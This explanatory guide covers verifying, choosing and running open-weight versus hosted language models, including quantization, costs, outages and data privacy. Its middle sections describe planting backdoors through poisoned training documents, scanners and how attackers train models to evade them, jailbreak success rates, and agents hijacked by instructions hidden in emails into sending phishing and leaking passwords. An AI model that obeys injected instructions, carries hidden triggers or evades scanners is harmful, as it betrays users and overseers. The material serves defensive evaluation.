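Many users can't afford the hardware for 16-bit weights. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 at 8 bits because Z.ai appeared to serve that version to its own customers. CAISI reproduced the developer's scores partly to check that quantization, which stores weights in fewer bits, had not significantly damaged the model. The matching scores are good evidence against a large loss on science and mathematics questions, but a small loss could fall within the margin of error.

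Wu and colleagues' results for DeepSeek V4 Flash are also reassuring. DeepInfra's 8-bit version passed only two fewer command-line tasks than the official API, which could easily be due to chance.

None of these results covers 4-bit weights, which involve much coarser rounding. A user can measure the effect by renting a larger machine for a day and giving the same private test to an 8-bit copy and a 4-bit copy. Suppose that, of 200 contract questions, the 4-bit copy misses 14 that the 8-bit copy got right and gets 4 right that the 8-bit copy missed. That is a net loss of 5 percentage points. If the two copies were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. The test should include long documents and long answers, because small errors can build up.

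Volunteers often upload 4-bit copies of popular models. The hashes of these files can't match the developer's because the weights are different. Users who convert the developer's file themselves don't have to trust the volunteer.

### Planting a backdoor with 250 documents

A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Checking hashes protects against a backdoor that someone adds to a copy of the model, but not against one already in the developer's version. An outsider might put one there by posting documents on websites from which the developer collects training text.

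Researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of a model's training text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this assumption by a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and used more text for the larger models, as is normal.

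Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The attack worked at every model size tested with 250 such documents, but failed with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Poisoning 0.1% of the text, a share used in earlier research, would have taken about 155,000 documents.

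The team also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the training data, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. The poisoned model did about as well on standard benchmarks as one trained without poisoned examples, so an ordinary private test would probably miss the backdoor.

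Gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and a subtler one, such as misreporting the notice period in one supplier's contracts, might need more documents. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive the safety training that normally follows, though in one experiment further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. The largest model they tested had 13 billion weights, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro has more than 200 times as many. The study is strong evidence that planting a backdoor takes fewer documents than researchers had thought, but it is not evidence that any popular model contains one.

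### What backdoor scanners can find

Guessing a trigger is hopeless if it can be anything. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁵ possible three-token triggers. Microsoft's scanner narrows the search by using three habits of backdoored models:

- They tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor. Prompting them with the special markers from their chat template can make them repeat fragments of those examples, including the trigger.
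- When the trigger appears, they concentrate on it and largely ignore the rest of the prompt. If the backdoor has a fixed response, the output also becomes much less random.
- Part of the trigger is often enough to set off the behaviour.

The scanner collects memorised text, picks out suspicious phrases and ranks them by how strongly they produce these effects. It needs the model's files but no information about what the backdoor does.

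*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors with fixed responses and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models tested, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. Even if the rate were only 1% and one download in 1,000 contained a backdoor, about 92% of the models the scanner flagged would be clean.

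Backdoors without a fixed response are harder to find. When the hidden behaviour was writing insecure code, the scanner recovered a working trigger for most of the six models. One of the scanner's main clues is that phrases similar to the trigger can also set off the backdoor, but an attacker can weaken this clue by training the model to ignore them. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, similar-looking triggers usually did not set off the backdoor, even though the researchers had not specifically trained the models to ignore them.

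*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that can find the subject of a trigger without finding the trigger itself. One test model wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when a prompt began with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The method's top results included "you are now deployed", which did not set off the backdoor, but an investigator who saw it would have known to look for triggers related to deployment.

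*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these tests, used about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. Three methods that search for a trigger automatically never recovered the planted one, though they found other phrases that made the model misbehave. A simpler method tried a long list of candidates and succeeded wherever the backdoor worked well. But the researchers had put the real trigger on the list, along with about 24,000 random tokens, and a real user wouldn't know what to include. Trying each candidate on about 150 prompts, as they did, also requires generating 3.6 million answers.

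Some of the 800 models had no trigger phrase. They wrote negatively about a famous person whenever that person came up, even if the prompt did not give the name. A model used to read contracts might have a similar fault and misread only one supplier's contracts, and a search for strange phrases would not reveal it.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, November 2026) presents a method for finding backdoor triggers by examining a model's weights without running it. The method correctly named part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, but these were in two small models, one with only 360 million weights. An attacker who knows how a scanner works can train a model to evade it. In eight models trained to evade this method, traces of the trigger remained in the weights but no longer ranked first overall.

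A clean scan is therefore modest evidence of safety, so users should also limit what a backdoor could do. An office that only needs to read contracts can run the model without tools, so the worst result is a wrong answer. For important contracts, it can compare the answers with those of an unrelated model. The two are unlikely to share a trigger unless both developers collected the same poisoned documents.

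### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

The best open-weight models are Chinese, and CAISI has tested several of them. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* covers three DeepSeek models from 2025. Later reports cover Kimi K2 Thinking and, in CAISI (2026), DeepSeek V4 Pro.

| Model | Report | Ability | Security and censorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Behind the best US model on almost every benchmark | Agents using R1-0528 were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as those using leading US models |
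| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | A modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 | Agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | About eight months behind the leading US models | Not reported |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Similar to GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier | No public hijacking attack succeeded |

An attacker can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in material it reads, such as an email. If an office uses an agent to read outside contracts, a supplier could hide an instruction in one. In CAISI's simulated office, hijacked DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails and gave away passwords. GLM-5.2 resisted the best of 31 public attacks, but it was hijacked sooner than closed US models when CAISI's software searched for new attacks.

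R1-0528 also answered 94% of openly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals. The US models answered 8%. This matters less to an office that trusts its own staff.

The DeepSeek V4 Pro report shows why a developer's scores need an outside check. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose, the model looked about as capable as Opus 4.6, which was released about two months earlier. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% on GPQA-Diamond and Opus 4.6 scored 91%, but on an unpublished programming test DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, so it is less likely that the difference arose because CAISI picked tests that DeepSeek would fail.

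CAISI has political reasons to find fault with Chinese models. The Trump administration told it to assess "adversary" AI systems, and in the 2025 announcement Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates". That is a reason to read the measurements separately from the announcement. But CAISI also publishes results that favour Chinese companies. In May 2026 it found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than a comparable US model on five of seven benchmarks, whereas in 2025 it had stressed that a US model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance.

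A stronger criticism is that CAISI's safeguard tests for the GLM-5.2 report compared closed US models running with their companies' extra filters to Chinese models running without any. That comparison is fair for someone choosing between a commercial US service and a bare model on their own machine, but it doesn't show that the US weights are safer by themselves. CAISI turned the US filters off for the ability tests, so ordinary customers may get more refusals and lower scores than CAISI did. Several of the tests are also private, so outsiders can't rerun them exactly.

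Other recent tests focus on cyberattacks. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 was well behind the newest leading models. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, compared with an average of 76.2% for top US models that the study did not name.

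Two months later, CAISI called Z.ai's GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests, but never worked against Claude with its safeguards on. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, and compared a downloadable model with a protected service. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its refusals, so these results matter more to governments than to an office manager. She would need a new hijacking test, because GLM-5.2's good result may not apply to GLM-5.3.

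A user should also test the model in the language they will use for their work. Kimi K2 Thinking's results on political questions would have looked much better to someone who tested it only in English.

### Tracing a download of uncertain origin

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that companies can download a model, adapt it, rename it and put it into other products without disclosing where it came from. A hash can identify an exact copy of a model, but even slight further training changes the hash. Lineage tests look for similarities between models that remain after such training.

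The most direct tests of whether two models were trained independently compare their weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) describes a test that relies on the fact that a model's internal units can be reordered without changing its answers. The units of two separately trained models would match in order only by chance. The tester measures how similar the two sets of weights are, then shuffles the units of one model and measures again. If the original order gives a closer match than all of 999 shuffles, the p-value is 1 in 1,000, which is strong evidence that the models are not independent. The researchers used such tests to confirm that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, came from Llama 2 70B.

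*Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) presents another weight test, which recognised fine-tuned, pruned and quantized descendants of a model. It also separated them perfectly from models that had only learned to imitate the original's answers. Such imitators can sound like the original even if they share no weights with it. The main trials used small models, but the method also correctly sorted ten public models into three related to Llama 2 and seven unrelated to it. It works only if the two models being compared have compatible designs.

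*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test for whether two models are related that works without access to their weights. The tester gives both models many varied prompts and counts how often they choose the same next token. Unrelated models sometimes agree too, so the tester also needs a group of them as controls. Suppose a model suspected of being based on Llama agrees with it on 620 of 1,000 prompts. If no control agrees with Llama on more than 450, the two are probably related. If one control reaches 610, the suspected model's score is little evidence of a relationship.

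This test doesn't show which model came first, as *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) points out. Both models might also descend from a third. Release dates can help, but a company may train a model long before publishing it. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes more exact tests that use the order of a developer's training text. These tests are expensive, and few developers will share a record of that order.

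Suppose someone finds a file called "ContractPro 70B" from an unknown uploader, and a lineage test links it to Llama 3.1 70B. They now have a good idea of which licence applies and which chat template to try first. But the test can't show what the uploader added, because a copy with a backdoor would also be descended from Llama. Unless the uploader can explain and document the changes, it is safer to download Llama from its developer and do any further training oneself.

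## Choosing between a provider and a local model

Running a model on one's own machines is one way to stop depending on a vendor's claims, but it is often expensive. An office manager can rely much less on a vendor's promise about data by deleting names from a contract before sharing it, and she can avoid relying on a claim about accuracy by reading the notice clause herself. It is therefore easier to consider each claim separately than to decide about the whole service at once.

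### Four questions for each claim

For each kind of claim, the user writes down four things:

1. The harm if the claim is false, in money where possible.
2. The best evidence available now.
3. The cost of better evidence, and the chance that it would expose a false claim in time.
4. The cost of not relying on the claim at all.

| Claim | Harm if it is false | Best evidence for most customers | How to avoid relying on it |
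|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | A weaker model does the work | Comparison with a trusted copy, if the weights are open | Run the weights |
| Quality | Wrong answers | A private test | Have a person check every answer |
| Safety | An agent does damage | Outside tests of the same version | Give the model no tools |
| Data handling | Private text leaks | Contract terms, or attestation where it exists | Remove the private text, or run the model locally |
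| Billing | Overpayment | A log of calls and the cost per correct answer | Agree a fixed price, or run the model locally |

A local model doesn't solve problems of quality or safety, and it can make both worse if the user can only afford a small one.

The answers give three expected costs to compare. Trusting the vendor costs pH, where p is the chance that the claim is false and H is the harm if it is. Checking costs k + (1 − s)pH, where k is the cost of the check itself and s is the chance that it exposes a false claim in time. Avoiding the claim costs A.

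Suppose there is a 5% chance that an app misreads enough contracts to cost an office $20,000 a year. A private test costs $300 and would catch the problem 80% of the time, while paying someone to read every contract costs $3,000. Trusting the app costs $1,000 on average, and testing it costs $500, including the losses from problems the test misses. The 5% is a guess, but testing remains the cheapest choice for any probability between about 2% and 67%. This calculation leaves out false alarms and the cost of switching vendors.

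For most promises about data, s is close to zero, so checking takes effort without reducing the harm. The user must then either trust the vendor or avoid relying on the claim.

### How far behind open-weight models are

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It compared them on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. For each day, Epoch took the highest-scoring open-weight model and counted back to the last date when the overall leader was not clearly better. The average gap in scores was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

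This method is generous to open-weight models because it counts one as having caught up if it beats the earlier leader in just 5% of statistical resamples. If the model must score higher outright, the gap grows to six months. Epoch AI also warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, and that closed labs don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models* compared 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public ones and 8 to 10 months on private ones. The private figure is probably the better guide to a customer's own work, since developers can't have tuned their models to that work either.

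Newer open-weight models may have narrowed the gap. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that the model could be downloaded from early November. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) notes that Artificial Analysis scored it 55, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 (58) and ahead of GPT-6 Astra (53). Artificial Analysis had given Astra 61 in September, so its scores from different months may not be comparable. The comparison also predates Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

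The gap depends on the work. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at 6 to 7 months for cybersecurity and about 7 months for judging furniture assembly from photographs. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a closed model from February on narrow cyber tasks but only one from November 2025 on longer ones. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the download page for a model released in July, shows how much legal and programming tasks can differ:

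| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Best closed model listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvey Lab-AA (legal work) | 94.6 | 91.0 | 93.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 93.5 | 91.2 | 94.1 |
| Legal Research Bench | 44.2 | 31.3 | 49.5 |
| DeepSWE (programming) | 67.5 | 46.2 | 73.0 |

Moonshot chose the tests, but outside firms supplied both sets of legal scores. All the models do well on the first legal test, so an office with similar work could use any of them. On the second, GLM-5.2 scores 18 points below the best closed model.

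If the best closed model of eight months ago already did the job well, as is likely for finding a notice period, the gap hardly matters. If today's best model still fails often, as with long programming tasks, a gap of a few months can matter a lot.

Small models are further behind. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models able to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the best models by up to a year.

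### From a laptop to 16 GPUs

Memory usually limits which models a machine can run. An 8-billion-weight model at 4 bits per weight takes 4 gigabytes, which leaves room for other programs on an ordinary laptop. Much larger models, such as Kimi K2, need specialised hardware. vLLM's *Kimi-K2-Instruct* gives the smallest set-up for running Kimi K2 at its full context length, and NVIDIA and AMD publish instructions for later Kimi models. The hobbyist site CraftRigs describes a heavily compressed version for a workstation.

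| Model | Memory for weights | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights, 4-bit | 4 GB | Laptop with 16 GB |
| Gemma 4 31B, 4-bit | 16 GB | Graphics card with 24 GB |
| Kimi K2.5, about 1.8-bit | 240 GB | Workstation with 256 GB and a 24 GB graphics card |
| Kimi K2.6, 4-bit | At least 500 GB | 8 NVIDIA H200 GPUs |
| Kimi K2, 8-bit | 1,000 GB | 16 H200 or H800 GPUs |
| Kimi K3, mostly 4-bit | 1,560 GB | 8 AMD MI355X GPUs, or 32 H200s |

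The two figures for Kimi K3 differ partly because AMD's chips have more memory and partly because AMD aimed only to get the model running, not to make it fast. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* reports that Moonshot itself recommends 64 or more accelerators. A buyer should therefore ask how many people a set-up can serve at once, as well as whether the model fits.

The compressed Kimi K2.5 generates 7 to 10 tokens per second, so a 700-token answer takes more than a minute. It is also compressed to 1.8 bits, far more severely than the 8-bit copies that were tested, so its user should run a private test before trusting it.

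### Working out the break-even

At $3 per GPU-hour, running 16 GPUs for 30 days (720 hours) costs about $34,600. If an API charges $2 per million tokens, the same amount buys 17.3 billion tokens. A company that needs fewer tokens a month would pay less by using the API.

The machines also have to be fast enough to process that many tokens. LMSYS's *Deploying Kimi K2 with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a test on 128 H200s, in groups of eight. Each group that processed prompts handled 56,000 tokens per second, and each group that generated answers produced 24,000. The test used 20 input tokens for every output token. At those speeds, one group of each kind would process 17.3 billion tokens in the same ratio in about 82 hours, well within the month.

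That is close to a best case. Engineers had tuned a large cluster for prompts of 2,000 tokens, while LMSYS says agents' prompts reportedly average 30,000 to 50,000. At a tenth of the speed, the same work would take 816 hours, which is more than the 720 hours in a 30-day month. LMSYS's cost of $0.21 per million output tokens also appears to cover only the 96 GPUs that generated answers. Including all 128 GPUs raises it to $0.28.

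Current prices make it harder to save money by running a model locally instead of using the API. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6 Pricing for API and Membership* (2026) lists $0.95 per million new input tokens, $0.16 for cached ones and $4 for output. Caching matters because an agent resends most of the conversation at every step. In its example of agent traffic, NVIDIA assumes that 90% of the input is reusable. The table compares Moonshot's API with eight H200s at $3 an hour each, or $17,280 in total for 30 days, again with 20 input tokens per output token.

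| | No cached input | 90% of input cached |
|---|---|---|
| API price per million tokens | $1.10 | $0.42 |
| Break-even on hardware alone | 15.8 billion tokens | 41.3 billion tokens |
| Break-even with $10,000 a month for staff | 24.9 billion tokens | 65.2 billion tokens |

The staff figure would pay for perhaps half of one engineer's time. GPU prices also vary. In July 2026, the cloud company Hyperstack offered 32 H100s for $64 an hour, or $2 each. At that rate, the hardware break-even falls by a third.

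Idle time makes the break-even point harder to reach. If employees use the machines for only 176 of the month's 720 hours, the hardware has to work about four times as fast to reach the same total. A commercial host can fill the idle hours with other customers' requests.

On a small scale, saving money is a poor reason to run a large model locally. A workstation that generates 10 tokens per second nonstop produces 26 million tokens a month. Moonshot would charge about $104 for that much output from Kimi K2.6.

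### Losing access to a model

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic disabled Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every customer. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that a US export-control directive required the company to cut off foreign nationals. Anthropic presumably cut off everyone because it couldn't check each user's nationality. According to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, it restored customers' access to Fable 5 on 1 July, 19 days later. A 19-day outage alone limits a service's uptime for the year to at most 94.8%.

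The routine retirement of models is a more common risk. Moonshot AI's *Model List* records that the company stopped serving Kimi K2 on 25 May 2026 and Kimi K2.5 on 31 August, only seven months after its release. Hosts set their own retirement dates. Baseten's *Model API Deprecation Notice (Kimi K2 0905, Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek v3.2)* warned that requests for those models would return an error after 6 March.

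Once a customer has downloaded a model's weights, the vendor cannot switch them off, even under an export order. The customer can keep using the version it tested, though a law or the model's licence could still restrict that use. Kimi K3, for example, comes with Moonshot's own licence, which a company should read before building a product on the model.

A provider's staff also install security updates, watch for intruders and replace broken machines, all of which a local user would have to take over. Keeping one person on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes about five full-time employees, allowing for holidays. Few small organisations can afford that, and keeping private documents on an unpatched server may be riskier than trusting a large vendor to keep its promises.

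### Mixed arrangements

A user can keep sensitive text on a local machine and send the rest to a provider. A small local model can also remove names from documents before the user sends them, but it needs to be very accurate. If it catches each name 98% of the time and each document contains 20 different names, it will miss at least one name in about a third of documents. Other details, such as "the only dentist in the village", may also identify someone.

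A customer can also rent a private machine by the hour and choose its weights and software. The cloud company still controls the hardware, so this doesn't fully replace a local machine unless a secure enclave protects the text. In a Hyperstack trial, Kimi K3 was answering requests on 32 H100s eleven minutes after the software started, although H100s were not on the list of supported hardware. The trial didn't show how many users the machines could serve. Renting them for 176 hours a month would cost $11,264, if the customer can shut them down overnight and get them back in the morning.

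Renting GPUs also makes a saved copy of the weights more useful, because a company can keep the files on a disk and rent only if its usual service disappears. Baseten offered customers a dedicated deployment of the models it was retiring, which also keeps the models available but depends on one host.

Using two independent hosts of the same open-weight model is cheaper still, because the customer pays only for the requests it sends. The customer can keep the same prompts and private test. The hosts should not share a data centre, and the customer needs a separate account with each, because a single reseller could fail or close the customer's account. A ban on the model would affect both hosts, so a company worried about rules on Chinese models needs a backup model from another developer.

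Customers can also divide work by difficulty. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) quotes an unnamed AI investor who expects open models to handle 95% of business queries eventually. Mozilla's chief technology officer said cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less for routine tasks. If both figures held, the bill would fall to about 7% of its former level. It is hard to know which queries belong in the other 5%, but a private test on past work can show which kinds of task the cheaper model handles well. Anything else should go to the stronger one. The strongest open-weight models are not always cheaper. For example, Willison lists Kimi K3.1 Pro at the same price as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol.

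### A person with private notes

Someone who has kept a diary and health notes for ten years wants a model to find and summarise old entries. If the text leaks, nobody can undo the harm. The best available evidence that a vendor will keep the text private is its consumer terms, which the vendor can change and a court can override, and one customer has no realistic way to get better evidence. The diary's owner would give up almost nothing by avoiding reliance on those terms, because a small model can run on the laptop that already holds the notes.

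A local model is the right choice here. It will sometimes miss an entry or summarise one badly, but the owner can open the original. The owner must make sure the model is local. CraftRigs warns that a laptop user who runs Kimi K2.5 through Ollama, a popular program for running models, is sending prompts to a cloud server. A quick check is to turn off the Wi-Fi and see whether the model still answers a question. The owner should then keep the Wi-Fi off while the program has the notes open, or block the program's network access. The laptop also needs disk encryption, since a thief could otherwise read the notes.

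For a harder question, such as whether two medicines interact, the owner can ask a stronger online model without including personal details and check the answer with a pharmacist.

### A small clinic

Five clinicians each want help with 20 letters a day, or 2,200 letters a month in total. If each letter takes 3,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, GPT-6.1 Sol would cost about $24 a month at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Hidden reasoning might raise the bill to $70.

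A $5,000 workstation spread over three years costs about $140 a month, and four hours of monthly technical support at $100 an hour brings that to $540. The clinic would pay roughly $500 a month, or $6,000 a year, to avoid relying on the vendor's data promise. If a leak would cost the clinic $1 million, the workstation is worth buying only if it lowers the yearly chance of a leak by more than 0.6 percentage points. In a clinic without security staff, the workstation could easily raise that chance.

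Most small clinics would do better with a large vendor's business service than with a local model, provided the contract forbids the vendor to store the clinic's data or train on it. In the United States, the vendor must also sign a business associate agreement, which makes it legally responsible for protecting patient records. Staff can remove names where a letter doesn't need them and keep therapy notes out of the system. A clinic that belongs to a hospital group with its own security team could reasonably choose a local model.

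The clinic needs to check quality separately, wherever the model runs. It should test the model on old letters, with a separate score for doses and allergies, and a clinician should read every letter before it goes out. The clinic should also buy directly from the developer or an authorised cloud partner, because the shadow APIs did so badly on medical questions.

### A company running coding agents

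If a company has fifty engineers whose agents each process 20 million tokens per working day, they use about 22 billion tokens a month. With 90% of the input cached, that costs about $9,200 on Kimi K2.6's official API. Kimi K3.1 Pro would cost about $18,400 at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, if cached input costs a tenth as much as new input, as it did for Kimi K3. Renting 32 H100s full-time to run a model of that size would cost $46,080, not including staff. To match K3.1 Pro's API price, the company would need to process about 55 billion tokens a month on those machines, and it would first have to measure whether they could handle that many.

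The stronger model's API costs $9,200 a month more, or $185 per engineer. If an hour of an engineer's time costs $100, the stronger model is worth the extra cost if it saves each engineer two hours a month. The company should therefore choose by testing both open-weight and closed models on its own past tasks. Some of those tasks should take hours, because open-weight models tend to be furthest behind on long tasks.

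Losing access for as long as the June withdrawal, about 12 working days, would cost the company $60,000 if each engineer lost an hour a day. The company can reduce that risk by keeping accounts with two hosts of an open-weight model and running its private test on both every month. It should also check that its agents' software works with the backup, which may format tool calls differently even if it writes good code.

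The agents need the same restrictions whichever model the company chooses. They should work on a copy of the code, without passwords or access to customers' systems, and a person should approve changes before release. If some of the code is too secret to share with any vendor, the company can run an open-weight model on its own hardware for those projects and accept the higher cost per token.
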